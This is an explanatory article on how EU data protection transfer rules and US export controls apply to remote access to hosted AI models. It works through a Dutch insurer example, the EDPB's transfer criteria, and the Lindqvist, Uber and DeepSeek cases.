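# Rules on remote access to hosted AI models across national borders

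## What does it mean to use an AI model hosted in another country?

A hosted AI model runs on servers belonging to its developer or a cloud company, and customers use it over a network. The customer may be in one country, the servers in a second, and the engineers who keep the service running in several more. Remote access is the general term for using, viewing or administering data, a model or computing power from another location.

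Two bodies of law are relevant to remote access. Data protection law limits when an organisation may send information about people abroad, or let someone abroad see it. Export control law limits which goods, software and technical knowledge may go to foreign countries or foreign people. Both depend on whether something has crossed a border. This can be hard to determine for a hosted model, because different things travel in different directions and the most valuable part of the system usually stays where it is.

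A model's weights are the numbers that determine what output it produces from a given input. Developers set them by training the model on many examples. NTIA's *Background*, a chapter of a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, distinguishes people who hold a copy of the weights from people who can only send inputs and receive outputs. Someone with a copy can run the model on their own or rented computers, retrain it, remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer cannot take it back. A customer of a hosted model can do none of this with the weights. The customer has access only to an inference endpoint, the network address where their software sends prompts and receives the model's output.

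A Dutch insurer, for example, might send its claims to a model for summarising. The Irish subsidiary of a US company hosts the model in Frankfurt, and engineers in the US and a support contractor in India can open the logs. Under data protection law, the insurer is the controller because it decides why and how to use the personal data. The Irish subsidiary is a processor because it handles the data on the insurer's behalf. The US and India are third countries because they are outside the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Switzerland is also a third country, although commercial "European" regions often include it. Microsoft's *Overview of the EU Data Boundary* and OpenAI's developer guide *Your data* both include Switzerland in the regions they describe.

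The example is invented but close to real arrangements. Under OpenAI's data processing addendum, which took effect in January 2026, business customers in the EEA contract with an Irish company, which acts as processor and may pass their data to affiliates and outside firms abroad. In July 2026 OpenAI listed affiliates in the US, the UK and Japan that give technical and operational support, and a contractor in the Philippines, TaskUs, that handles customer support and some content moderation. Under Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, too, a business customer that puts personal data into a prompt is the controller and Anthropic is the processor.

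### The path of a request

A claims handler in the Netherlands wants a summary of a car accident claim. The insurer's software combines an instruction and the text of the claim into a prompt, and may attach a scanned medical report. It encrypts all of this and sends it to the model's endpoint in Germany, so the claimant's name, injuries and policy number leave the Netherlands.

A user's requests may not travel directly to the server hosting the model. According to Microsoft's *Continuing data transfers that apply to all EU Data Boundary Services*, variable network paths can occasionally take customers' traffic outside the EU, even on services designed to keep data within it. Since the traffic is encrypted in transit, where the provider decrypts it matters more than the route it takes. OpenAI uses the network company Cloudflare to decrypt requests, and Cloudflare decrypts those sent to OpenAI's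 European address within the European region.

Next, the provider sends the request to machines that run the model, which may be far from the customer. Customers who want a particular location often have to ask for it. According to Anthropic's *Data residency*, as of November 2026, a request could run in any available geography by default, and the only alternative was to restrict it to the US, at 1.1 times the normal price for newer models. Anthropic's *Where are your servers located?* lists the default destinations for business traffic as the US, Australia and selected countries in Europe and Asia, with storage in the US. Cloud companies tend to offer more specific choices. On Bedrock, through which Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, offers other companies' models, a customer can keep a request in a single region, let it move within a geography such as the EU, or let it go anywhere in the world, according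 to AWS's *Regional availability by models*.

A provider may run a model in one country and store the customer's data in another. Microsoft's *Data privacy*, which covers the models hosted in Microsoft's own cloud, describes a "Global" option under which Microsoft may process prompts in any geography where the model is available, while stored data stays in the geography the customer chose. Data residency, a provider's promise to keep data in a named region, may therefore cover only storage. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* calls the place where the model runs "inference residency". In November 2026, OpenAI let customers of its service for developers choose among ten storage regions, but it offered processing within the region only in the US, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. A British customer that chose to store its data in Britain could therefore still have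 its prompts processed in another country.

The model computes a reply in Frankfurt. The claim doesn't become part of the model. Microsoft describes its hosted models as stateless, meaning that they retain no prompts or outputs, but the machines around the model may hold copies for a while. OpenAI may keep encrypted intermediate results on the local machine for up to 24 hours, and it keeps files uploaded through its separate file service until the customer deletes them or they expire. If the insurer has connected the model to another company's tool, some of the claim may also go to that company, whose retention policy then applies. This border crossing is easy to miss because a promise about the model's region does not cover the tool.

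The output then travels back to the Netherlands. It is a new text, but a summary of a claim contains much of the claim's personal data.

A log of a request can remain after the model has answered it. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts, responses and the results of automated checks on them. Some customers can get approval to have their content left out, and OpenAI requires approval for some restricted arrangement of this kind before a customer may use a region outside the US. The details vary a good deal by model and product. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days and that its staff may read what the automated checks flag. Customers in one safeguards programme are exempt until the end of 2026. AWS stores these records in the region where the model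 ran, so the log of a request sent to another country is kept there. Customers of ChatGPT Business, OpenAI's product for company workspaces, may choose a storage region outside the US, but *Where your ChatGPT Business content is stored* says that safety and abuse-monitoring data stays in the US regardless.

Providers also keep routine logs of who used the service, when, and what went wrong. Microsoft acknowledges that some of these logs must contain fields that can identify people in order to be useful for finding faults and fraud. It replaces the identifiers with pseudonyms. Data residency promises usually don't cover account details, billing records or usage statistics.

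The weights do not move during any of this, but they had to reach Frankfurt first. If the US parent trained the model at home, a copy had already crossed the Atlantic. On Bedrock, according to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS copies the model maker's software into an account that AWS runs, one for each model maker in each region, and the model maker has no access to that account or to customers' prompts and outputs. The company that made the model is therefore separate from the company that can read the logs, whereas in the Dutch example both belong to the same group.

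### Five kinds of remote access

The claims handler is querying a model. Someone who queries a model receives its outputs but not a copy of the model. With enough queries, they can also get a fair idea of what it can do.

A contractor in India can read a stored log on screen while the file stays in Germany. According to Microsoft, staff outside the EU who need to see pseudonymised logs use a virtual desktop, which is a computer simulated on a physical machine inside the EU, and no data remains on their own devices. They can open only approved addresses and have no administrative control over the physical machine, and Microsoft's policies forbid bulk transfers.

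People with administrative access run, repair and monitor a system. Depending on their permissions, they may be able to change settings or copy files as well as read them. An American engineer who repairs the Frankfurt service may need to open claims data to find a fault. Providers try to make this rare. Microsoft staff have no default access to customer data. When automated repair fails, they get approval for a limited time and work from restricted computers that block removable media. Many services let the customer require its own approval for each case. A provider can also keep some of this work in the region where the model is deployed. For models deployed in the EEA, the Microsoft employees who review flagged prompts are also in the EEA.

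Obtaining or handling the weights is different from using the model remotely, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the provider. The engineers who install the model in Frankfurt handle its weights, as would a thief who copied them. The logs of the insurer's claims, however sensitive, would not let anyone rebuild the model, and the weights do not store those claims.

In the last kind, a customer rents the chips and brings its own model. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre without receiving the hardware, software or technology. This is the reverse of the insurer's position, since the customer has the weights but lacks the machines. The practice became a policy issue because of China. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026),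 companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced AI chips in the mid-2020s but apparently could rent time on them in data centres elsewhere, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of such chips. A US rule released in November 2026, summarised in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), addresses this kind of renting.

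One person can have several kinds of access at once. An engineer with administrative access to the Frankfurt servers might be able to both read the logs and copy the weights, and these acts would have quite different legal consequences.

### Two legal questions about one act

Under data protection law, the question is whether someone has transferred personal data to a third country. The EU's rules on this are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They are meant to stop people losing the protection of European law when their data leaves EU territory, according to *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities. A third country's government may have wider powers to demand the data, and claimants and European regulators may be able to enforce little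 against the company that holds it. The EDPB uses a three-part test to decide what counts as a transfer.

Under export control law, the question is whether someone has exported a controlled item. For the insurer's provider, the relevant law is US law because its parent company is American. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls on civilian items with military uses. BIS tightened earlier restrictions on advanced computing in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), with the stated aim of keeping China from obtaining technology to modernise its military in ways that threaten the US and its allies. The law firm Mayer Brown explained on Mondaq in 2026 that the controlled items are commodities, software and technology. Personal data isn't a controlled item merely because it is private.

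So one law protects the claimant, and the other protects the security of the US and its allies. They also differ in who counts as foreign. For the insurer's data, the foreigners are the engineers in the US and the contractor in India. For the American company's model, they are the Dutch insurer, the Irish subsidiary and the same contractor in India. The table shows what each question would be about for several acts, but not how the law answers it.

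| Act | Personal data involved | Possible controlled item |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer sends a claim to Frankfurt | The claimant's details | The model, if a Dutch company's use of it counts as receiving something |
| An engineer in the US opens the log | The same details, now visible in the US | None leaves the US; the log comes in from Germany |
| The contractor in India opens the log | The same details, now visible in India | Any technical detail of the model that the log or the support tools reveal |
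| The US parent copies the weights to Frankfurt | None of the insurer's claims | The weights |
| A customer rents chips in Frankfurt for its own model | Whatever the customer loads onto them | The computing power, though the chips stay put |

The answers can also differ for a single prompt. Suppose the insurer asks the model to look for security flaws in its own software, and the prompt contains no personal data. Sending the prompt then transfers no personal data, wherever the model runs and whoever reads the log. Export controls may still apply if the model is good enough at finding flaws. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models.

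## When does remote access count as a data transfer under EU law?

Chapter V of the GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to third countries, but the GDPR does not define a transfer, which leaves unclear whether remote access counts as one. European regulators treat it as a transfer if certain conditions hold. When they do, a contractor in India that opens a log of personal data stored in Germany is receiving a transfer, even though the log stays on the German server.

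### The Lindqvist judgment

In *Case C-101/01 Lindqvist* (2003), the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide a related question, whether Bodil Lindqvist had transferred personal data to third countries by putting it on a web page. The case arose from criminal proceedings against her in Sweden, when the GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive, was in force. Lindqvist argued that the page was on a server in the EEA, so at most she had transferred the data to the company hosting it.

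The Court agreed with her that putting data on a web page was not a transfer to a third country, even though people there could then open the page. According to Interlex, the Court reasoned that the internet was at an early stage when the EU drew up the directive, and that the chapter on transfers contained no criteria for internet use. The Court therefore would not presume that the legislature had meant to cover such a case. Under the opposite ruling, anyone in Europe who named a person on a public web page would have made a transfer to every country with an internet connection.

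The ruling covers only an individual in Lindqvist's position. *The First ECJ Interpretation of the Data Privacy Directive* on Mondaq says the Court did not decide whether the website's host had made a transfer. Lindqvist's case also differs from one in which a company gives a foreign contractor a support account, because the company chooses who gets access and she published a page open to anyone. Still, the judgment makes it harder to argue that data has been transferred abroad whenever someone abroad could look at it.

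### The three criteria

When the EDPB finalised its guidelines on transfers in February 2023, it described the relevant case law as limited and cited Lindqvist as an example. It then set out its own test. A transfer takes place when all three of these criteria are met:

1. A controller or processor (the "exporter") is subject to the GDPR for the processing in question.
2. The exporter sends the personal data to another controller, joint controller or processor (the "importer"), or makes it available to the importer in some other way.
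3. The importer is in a third country, whether or not the GDPR applies to it, or is an international organisation.

Joint controllers are parties that decide together why and how to use personal data.

The first criterion depends on what a company does with the data, and a company outside the EU can meet it. Under Article 3, the GDPR covers processing connected with the activities of an establishment in the EU. It also covers foreign companies that target people in the EU or monitor them. In one of the EDPB's examples, a foreign online clothing shop that targets EU customers makes a transfer when it passes their orders to a processor outside the EEA, although neither company is in Europe. If an Italian guest books on the website of a New York hotel that does not target or monitor people in the EEA, the GDPR does not apply to the hotel. If she books through a European travel agency, the agency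 makes a transfer when it passes her details to the hotel.

A processor can be an exporter too. When a French processor subcontracts part of its work to a company outside the EEA, the processor must comply with Chapter V, and the controller that hired it is also responsible. A European processor makes a transfer even when it returns data to the foreign client that supplied it, including data about people who are not in the EU. This is a transfer because the processor is subject to the GDPR based on where it is established, and the client is a separate controller in a third country.

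The guidelines are not binding. They show how the authorities that enforce the GDPR interpret it, but a court could interpret it differently. The EDPB acknowledged that the lack of a definition of "transfer" creates legal uncertainty, and it asked the European Commission to pay particular attention to the issue when reviewing the GDPR.

### Making data available

Remote access falls under the second half of the second criterion, making data available. According to the EDPB, an exporter can do this by creating an account, granting access rights to an existing account, accepting an effective request for remote access, embedding a hard drive or giving someone the password to a file. If the three criteria are met, displaying data on a screen in a third country is enough, even if the importer doesn't receive a copy. The EDPB mentions support, troubleshooting and administration as examples. A system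 that lets a contractor read data but not download it may reduce the risk of misuse, but it does not prevent a transfer.

It is less clear whether unused access counts as a transfer. Most of the acts on the EDPB's list are complete before anyone has seen any data. If an administrator creates an account on Monday for a contractor who first logs in on Friday, or never logs in, the data is available to the contractor from Monday on a literal reading. The purpose of Chapter V supports this reading, because a foreign government could order the contractor to log in and the exporter might learn of it too late.

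It can also be argued that a transfer happens only when someone abroad actually opens the data. In the EDPB's example of a foreign support company, the company does open the data, and the EDPB attributes the transfer to that access. In Lindqvist, the possibility of access was not enough. If nobody has opened a file, no data has reached the third country for its laws to affect.

The literal reading seems stronger when the exporter has given a particular company working access to the data, which Lindqvist had not done. A company that relies on the other reading would also have to show that nobody ever used the account. Even under the literal reading, if foreign staff must ask someone in Europe to approve access, the data becomes available to them only once the request is approved.

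### Five examples

The EDPB illustrates the criteria with twelve examples. Five are particularly useful for remote access, because similar-looking facts lead to different answers.

| Example | Transfer? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A shopper in Italy enters her address on a foreign shop's website | No | There is no exporter (second criterion) |
| 8. An employee of a Polish company opens its database on a business trip | No | There is no separate importer (second criterion) |
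| 9. An Irish subsidiary stores staff records in its foreign parent's database | Yes | The parent is a separate party, so the second criterion is met |
| 11. A foreign support company opens data stored in the EU | Yes | The support company is a separate processor in a third country |
| 12. A Danish company uses an EU processor whose foreign parent has no access | No | The processor is in the EU (third criterion) |

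The employee and the support company both view data on an EU server from a third country, but only the support company's access is a transfer. The EDPB regards an employee as an integral part of the employer, so the data stays with one controller when George, the Polish company's employee, opens the database to finish a memo. The support company is a separate processor working for its European customers. If George sent the data to another company during his trip, his employer would be making a transfer.

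The EDPB's reasoning does not depend on George's trip being short, so an employee who lives abroad would presumably be treated the same way, provided that her employer is the European company and not a local subsidiary. This makes the test somewhat formal, because a border official who seizes a laptop or an authority that demands a password is just as much of a threat when the person involved is an employee.

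The formal test also has large effects within corporate groups, because companies in the same group can be separate controllers or processors. In the example, the Irish subsidiary is the controller of its staff records because it is the employer, and the parent stores them on its behalf. Under the GDPR, the subsidiary has disclosed the data to someone else, even though staff in both places might say they work for the same company. An engineer employed by the parent therefore can't rely on George's example when opening the subsidiary's data.

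Maria, the shopper in Italy, is outside Chapter V for a different reason. She sends her own data, and an individual who does this is neither a controller nor a processor, so the example has no exporter. The GDPR applies directly to the shop because it specifically targets the EU market, even though it has no presence there.

The Danish example addresses the worry that a foreign government might obtain data in Europe through a parent company. The processor handles the data only in the EU, and nobody outside the EU has access, including the parent. Hiring this processor is not a transfer, even if foreign law applies to the processor and might require it to hand over data. But if the processor complies with such a request, that disclosure is a transfer. If it does so against the Danish company's instructions, it becomes a controller in its own right for that processing. If the parent's engineers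 could open the data for support, the case would look much more like that of the foreign support company.

### Duties that remain without a transfer

If there is no transfer, Chapter V does not apply, but the company must still comply with the rest of the GDPR. The EDPB's guidelines cite the general principles in Article 5, the controller's responsibility under Article 24, the duty of security under Article 32, and the rules on reporting breaches and assessing risky processing in advance. A controller must take account of the laws of the country where the processing happens, including any that give the government excessive powers to obtain data.

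Because of these duties, the EDPB says, a controller may well conclude that it needs extensive security measures, or that processing the data in a particular country would be unlawful even without a transfer. It might, for example, forbid employees to take their laptops there. The controller should normally tell people that it intends to process their data outside the EU. The Danish company must also choose a processor that offers sufficient guarantees, and the EDPB says that a processor's reliability may be in doubt if foreign law could prevent it from fulfilling its obligations.

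So the difference between George and the support company is smaller in practice than the table suggests. George's employer mainly avoids having to find a transfer tool, which is a legal basis such as a set of approved contract terms. The employer would struggle to sign such a contract anyway, since there is no second party. The EDPB notes that the GDPR's contractual tools are designed for two separate entities.

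### Uber and data that people supply themselves

In many online services, a person in Europe sends data straight to a server abroad. If Maria's case covered all of them, a company could avoid Chapter V by having its users send the data. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), considered such an arrangement in *Besluit tot oplegging bestuurlijke boete* (2024), its decision of 22 July 2024 to fine Uber €290 million.

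The case began in France, where a human rights organisation complained on behalf of Uber drivers, eventually 172 of them. Drivers in the EEA had contracts with Uber B.V., the group's Dutch company. The data they entered in an app went to US servers run by the parent, Uber Technologies Inc. It included account and location data and, depending on national rules, could also include identity documents, criminal records and health data. Drivers' requests to see or delete their data also went to the US servers. The Dutch company and its parent were joint controllers.

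Uber argued that there was no exporter, because a driver's phone sent the data directly to the US parent without any technical involvement by the Dutch company, and under the EDPB's guidelines an individual's direct disclosure of data to the recipient is not a transfer. Uber said the analysis should follow how the data actually moved, and that being a joint controller did not mean the Dutch company itself had made the data available. It accused the AP of inventing a new rule.

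The AP decided that the Dutch company was the exporter and the US parent the importer. The Court of Justice reads "controller" broadly to give people effective and complete protection, and the AP read "exporter" the same way. On a narrow reading, drivers would have had no exporter to hold responsible for the transfer.

The AP then looked at how much choice the drivers had. Uber decided which data they had to provide, wrote the contract terms without negotiation and designed the app so that nobody could work without entering the data. It also decided that the data would be processed in the US. Staff at Uber's support centres in Europe even helped drivers take and upload the required profile photo. The AP concluded that Uber was using the app as a technical tool to send data from the EEA to the US, and that the driver's role in the process was of little importance.

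This is convincing on the facts, but the AP had to stretch the guidelines. Under them, the second criterion is not met when people disclose data directly to the recipient, and there is no exception for people with little choice. The AP answered that none of the guidelines' examples deals with a working relationship of this kind. A footnote in the guidelines on cookies, the small files that websites place on a visitor's device, gives some support to the AP's approach. The EDPB treats data disclosed through cookies as sent by the website's operator, although it comes from the visitor's device. Much of what Uber collected was similar, since the app gathered data from drivers' phones continuously.

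The easiest way to reconcile Uber with Maria's case is that Maria dealt directly with a clothing shop that had no company in the EU, whereas the drivers had a contract with a Dutch company that shared control over their data. A group whose European subsidiary contracts with its users should therefore not count on the exception. It is harder to say how far the decision extends to ordinary consumers, because the AP put a lot of weight on the drivers' dependence on Uber for their income, and someone who uses a free app for fun can more easily stop.

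Chapter V is partly meant to compensate for the difficulty of enforcing the GDPR abroad. Oddly, the distinction leaves the clothing shop's collection of data from Maria outside the chapter, even though enforcement is hardest against companies like the shop, which have no European presence.

Others shared the AP's reading. According to the EDPB's *Dutch SA imposes a fine of 290 million euro on Uber*, the AP reached the decision through the EU's cooperation procedure for cross-border cases, with all but seven of the national authorities involved. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) was not surprised by the result because authorities generally interpret "transfer" broadly.

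### Importers already bound by the GDPR

Uber's more general objection, which many foreign companies could raise, was that the GDPR already applied directly to the US parent under Article 3, so the drivers were protected wherever their data went. On this view, Chapter V is meant to cover recipients that the GDPR would otherwise not reach, and applying it to a company already bound by the GDPR adds a second set of rules for no benefit. Uber also argued that applying both sets of rules would treat foreign companies worse than European ones, contrary to the EU's commitments under world trade agreements.

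In its guidelines, the EDPB noted that even if the GDPR binds the importer, local laws may conflict with it, and the problems of government access and enforcement abroad remain. Data also loses the protection of other EU and national laws when it leaves the EU. The EDPB accepted that a transfer tool for such importers should not repeat the GDPR's requirements. The tool should address the risks created by the importer's location, for example by setting out what to do when a foreign authority asks for data.

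The AP adopted this reasoning and added an argument based on Article 44, which opens Chapter V. That article makes transfers subject to both the chapter's conditions and the GDPR's other provisions, which suggests that the two sets of rules apply together. The AP dismissed the trade argument because, under settled case law, companies cannot use the world trade agreements to override EU legislation in this way.

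The Commission's position was more helpful to Uber. Standard contractual clauses, one of the main transfer tools, are contract terms approved by the Commission. The version it adopted in June 2021 is for importers whose processing is not subject to the GDPR. Uber had standard contractual clauses between its Dutch and US companies but removed them on 6 August 2021, after concluding from the Commission's explanation that they did not apply to a company in its parent's position. Uber also took the lack of suitable clauses as a sign that the Commission did not think Chapter V applied.

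That last inference is weak. When the Commission said in its questions and answers that the 2021 clauses were unsuitable, it also said that it was developing an additional set for importers already subject to the GDPR, which would make little sense if those importers needed no transfer tool. Since July 2023, the Commission's adequacy decision for the US has also allowed transfers to American companies that certify under an agreed framework. The decision states that it does not affect the direct application of the GDPR to those companies, so the Commission evidently expected some of them to be subject to both the framework and the GDPR.

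Uber's complaint to the AP that it had no suitable clauses to use in the meantime is stronger. The promised clauses were still in development when the EDPB finalised its guidelines in February 2023. The EDPB identified standard clauses and individually drafted ones as the most relevant tools for importers subject to the GDPR, but suitable standard clauses did not yet exist, and individually drafted ones need an authority's approval. The AP replied that this gap did not mean Uber needed no transfer tool, and that Uber had not applied to it for any other. It did not say which tool Uber should have used. Data Protection Report's *Lessons on international transfers to the US* (2024) suggests that the AP may have had binding corporate rules in mind, which are internal rules for transfers within a group. A company whose importer is subject to the GDPR needs to check what the Commission currently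 offers before it signs the 2021 clauses.

### The fine and Uber's challenge

The AP found that Uber broke Article 44 from the day it removed the clauses until 27 November 2023, when the US parent certified under the new framework. It also rejected Uber's fallback argument that exceptions for performing contracts covered the transfers.

The maximum fine was €1.37 billion, or 4% of the group's worldwide annual turnover of about €34.2 billion. The AP rated the breach as highly serious, partly because of its length, the sensitivity of the data and the drivers' dependence on Uber. Under the EDPB's method for calculating fines, the starting point for such a breach is 20% to 100% of the maximum, which here meant at least €274 million. The AP chose €290 million, close to the bottom of the range, after considering factors including the number of people affected and the fact that the breach had ended.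 It made no further adjustment, although Uber had warned that news of a fine could affect its share price.

The fine is not final. Uber contests the decision, and the appeal could take four years, according to Privacy International's *Dutch DPA fines Uber €290 million*. Under the decision's terms, an objection suspends the fine, and the AP will not collect it until any legal proceedings have ended. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026), which covers a separate case about automated decisions, reports that three earlier Dutch fines against Uber, presumably including this one, were still unresolved in August 2026.

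## Which uses of a hosted model are transfers of personal data?

None of the twelve examples in the EDPB's guidelines on transfers involves an AI model, but most uses of a hosted model resemble one of them closely enough to classify. Classifying a use mainly means identifying which company receives or can see the data, and where that company is. The server's location alone does not decide the question, since a prompt can be a transfer even if the model runs in Germany and can go directly to a server in Asia without being one.

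### Consumers who use a foreign chatbot

A woman in Milan asks a chatbot about her back pain and gives her name, age and medication. The chatbot's provider is in a third country and has no office in the EU, but it offers its service to Europeans. Like Maria, the clothing shop's customer, the woman is entering her own details, so this is not a transfer. The rest of the GDPR still binds the provider.

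The provider may well transfer the conversation next. If it passes the conversation to a separate company that runs its servers or reviews flagged chats, it is an exporter, even if both companies are in the same third country. The same is true of the clothing shop when it passes orders to a processor. If the provider has a European subsidiary that contracts with users and shares control over their data, the Dutch decision against Uber suggests that a transfer occurs as soon as the user types.

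A user who asks a hosted model about her brother's depression is supplying someone else's data, so the rule for people who supply their own data does not apply. She is probably still not an exporter, because the GDPR does not cover what individuals do for purely personal or household purposes, as the EDPB notes. The provider is not exempt, because it handles the brother's data as a business. The exemption also does not cover work. A self-employed physiotherapist who pastes in a patient's notes is a controller, and she makes a transfer if the provider is in a third country.

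An employee who pastes a customer's file into a free foreign chatbot probably makes the employer an exporter, just as an employee who sent data to another company abroad would. The employer could argue that the employee was acting for private purposes and against company rules. If that argument succeeded, it might change who the exporter was, but the customer's data would still be abroad.

### DeepSeek

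DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, offers a chatbot of this kind, and its app became popular in Europe in January 2025. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the two companies behind the app what data they collected and where they stored it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante disagreed. On 30 January 2025 it ordered them to limit their processing of Italian users' data immediately, and it opened an investigation. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. The main dispute was therefore whether the GDPR applied at all, which has to be settled before any question about transfers.

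The Berlin authority relied on the transfer rules. In May 2025 it asked DeepSeek to make its transfers to China lawful, stop them or withdraw its app in Germany. DeepSeek did not comply, and on 27 June the authority reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It said that DeepSeek passed users' chats, uploaded files and location data to processors in China, that the Commission had not recognised China's data protection as adequate, and that DeepSeek had not shown that the data would have equivalent protection there. The report required Apple and Google to assess the complaint and decide for themselves whether to remove the app.

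German users type their data directly into a Chinese company's app, which would not be a transfer under the reasoning in Maria's case. Berlin's reference to processors in China could reconcile its position with that case, because DeepSeek would be the exporter when it hands the data to another company, even though both are in China. If this is right, a foreign chatbot company that used only its own servers and staff would make no transfer. It would still have to justify storing Europeans' conversations in China under the GDPR's security rules, but Chapter V would not apply.

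### Prompts from a business

Sending a claim to the Irish subsidiary that runs the Dutch insurer's model is not a transfer, because the subsidiary is in the EEA. Returning the summary to the Netherlands is not a transfer either. Like George, the travelling Polish employee, a claims handler who reads the summary on a business trip to Turkey does not make a transfer.

If the Irish subsidiary instead sends the prompt outside the region, to machines that its American affiliate operates, the subsidiary is the exporter, the affiliate is the importer and the insurer shares responsibility. Sending the same claim through the same software may therefore be a transfer or not, depending on the location setting the insurer chose.

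If the insurer buys directly from a foreign company, it becomes the exporter itself. In one of the EDPB's examples, an Austrian company makes a transfer by giving its customers' data to a processor abroad. The answer is less clear if an American provider with no European subsidiary rents servers in Frankfurt. The data stays in Germany, but the third criterion concerns the importer's location, and this importer is in the US. The Danish example is little help here, because its processor was an EU company. Treating these prompts as transfers is safer, and the case for doing so is strong if anyone in the US can open them.

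### Output that goes abroad

A retailer in Mexico uses the Frankfurt model to answer emails from its Mexican customers. The Irish subsidiary is the retailer's processor and is returning data to a foreign client, so every reply that contains a customer's name is a transfer to Mexico, even though the name came from there. This result is hard to justify by the purpose of Chapter V, because European law did not protect these customers until their retailer chose a server in Germany.

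The purpose fits better when the data is European. Suppose an analyst at a Canadian company queries a hosted model that can search a German firm's customer records. If the output includes a customer's details, the German firm has made those details available to a separate company abroad. If the analyst is instead an employee of the German firm, there is no importer. The answer is less clear when the user is a private individual in Canada. The criteria require the importer to be a controller or processor, and someone satisfying personal curiosity is unlikely to be either. The provider would still need a legal basis for disclosing the data.

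### Staff who read prompts and logs

Suppose an automated check flags one of the insurer's prompts because the claim describes a stabbing. If the check runs on the German server, it sends nothing abroad. But if a reviewer at a contractor in the Philippines then opens the prompt, that is a transfer, as in the EDPB's example of the foreign support company. The provider's reason for looking doesn't matter. It is also a transfer if the reviewer reads a retained log weeks later or opens a conversation to investigate a customer's complaint.

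In the Dutch example, the engineers in the US work for the parent company, so when they open a log, the Irish subsidiary is the exporter and the parent is the importer. The contractor in India is a separate importer. If the Irish subsidiary hired it, the subsidiary is again the exporter. If the parent hired it, the parent is passing on data it has already received. This is an onward transfer, which the GDPR also restricts. The insurer should therefore find out who hired the contractor, which a list of subcontractors may not show.

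Storing a log can be a transfer even if no one reads it. The EDPB treats storage in a service provider's cloud outside the EEA as a transfer if the three criteria are met. A provider that runs the model in Frankfurt but keeps its safety logs with an American affiliate makes a transfer when it saves them there. Microsoft has employees in the EEA review flagged prompts for models deployed there, which avoids a transfer to reviewers outside the EEA, but a customer also needs to know where the records are stored.

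It can be unclear who controls the review. The insurer decides why its claims go to the model, but the provider may decide on its own to keep prompts and look for misuse. The EDPB determines roles by what the parties actually do, so the provider may be a controller for the review even if the contract calls it a processor. A foreign reviewer's access would be a transfer whether the provider is a controller or a processor, but the provider's role affects who is responsible for it. A controller is responsible for transfers that its processor makes on its behalf, but less directly for those that another controller makes for its own purposes.

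### Agents that use foreign tools

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by choosing steps and using other software. The insurer's agent might check repair costs with a pricing service in the US and include the claimant's name and number plate in its request. The exporter is the company on whose behalf the agent sends the data, because the agent is software and can't be an exporter itself.

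If the insurer connected the pricing service, the insurer is the exporter. If the provider supplies it as part of its own service, the closest EDPB example is a French processor that passes work to a foreign subcontractor. By that analogy, the provider is the exporter and the insurer shares responsibility. Even a web search can disclose personal data if the agent puts a name and an injury into the query. The company can avoid the transfer by removing the personal details before the agent calls the tool.

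The rule that a processor must follow the controller's documented instructions, including those about transfers, is harder to apply to agents. A person who writes such instructions usually has a list of recipients in mind, but an agent may choose a tool that nobody at the insurer has heard of. One could treat the insurer's general permission to use tools as the instruction, or say that the provider exceeded its instructions, which could make it a controller for that disclosure. The first view seems more natural if the insurer turned on open-ended tool use, and the second if the provider added a tool without telling the insurer.

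### Prompts and logs with the names removed

The insurer might replace names with codes before sending its claims, and keep the list that links the codes to the names. The GDPR calls this pseudonymisation. In September 2025, the Court of Justice considered whether such data is still personal data for someone who does not have the list.

According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *EDPS v SRB (Concept of personal data)* (2025), the case began when the Spanish bank Banco Popular collapsed in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It sent some of the comments, pseudonymised, to the advisory firm Deloitte. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, that the SRB had not told them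 about Deloitte.

The Court held that pseudonymised data is not personal data for everyone in all cases. If the coding prevents a recipient from identifying people, the data may not be personal for that recipient. The SRB still had to tell people about Deloitte, because that duty arose when it collected the comments, when it could identify who wrote them. The Court also held that personal opinions are by nature closely linked to the person who expresses them, which matters for prompts because they often contain opinions.

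The judgment did not concern Chapter V. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, a draft adopted in July 2026, comes closer to answering the question for hosted models. When a company processes data on a controller's behalf, the EDPB assesses whether the data are personal from the controller's perspective. The insurer can link the codes to claimants, so the claims are personal data for its processor too. The draft includes the transfer rules among the processor's duties. The same would presumably apply to a foreign support contractor. In *Anonymous to whom*, the law firm Slaughter and May therefore finds the draft less helpful for processors than for other recipients. Consultation on the draft closed on 30 October 2026.

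An independent recipient has a better argument that it receives no personal data. In the draft's example, a hospital sends patient records without identifying details to a research institute that decides for itself how to use them, and the EDPB assesses the data from the institute's perspective. If such an institute were abroad and couldn't identify anyone, the data would not be personal for the institute but would still be personal for the hospital. The judgment supports assessing the duty to inform from the sender's position, but it does not establish whose position counts for Chapter V. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation* lists Chapter V among the provisions raised at an event on these issues.

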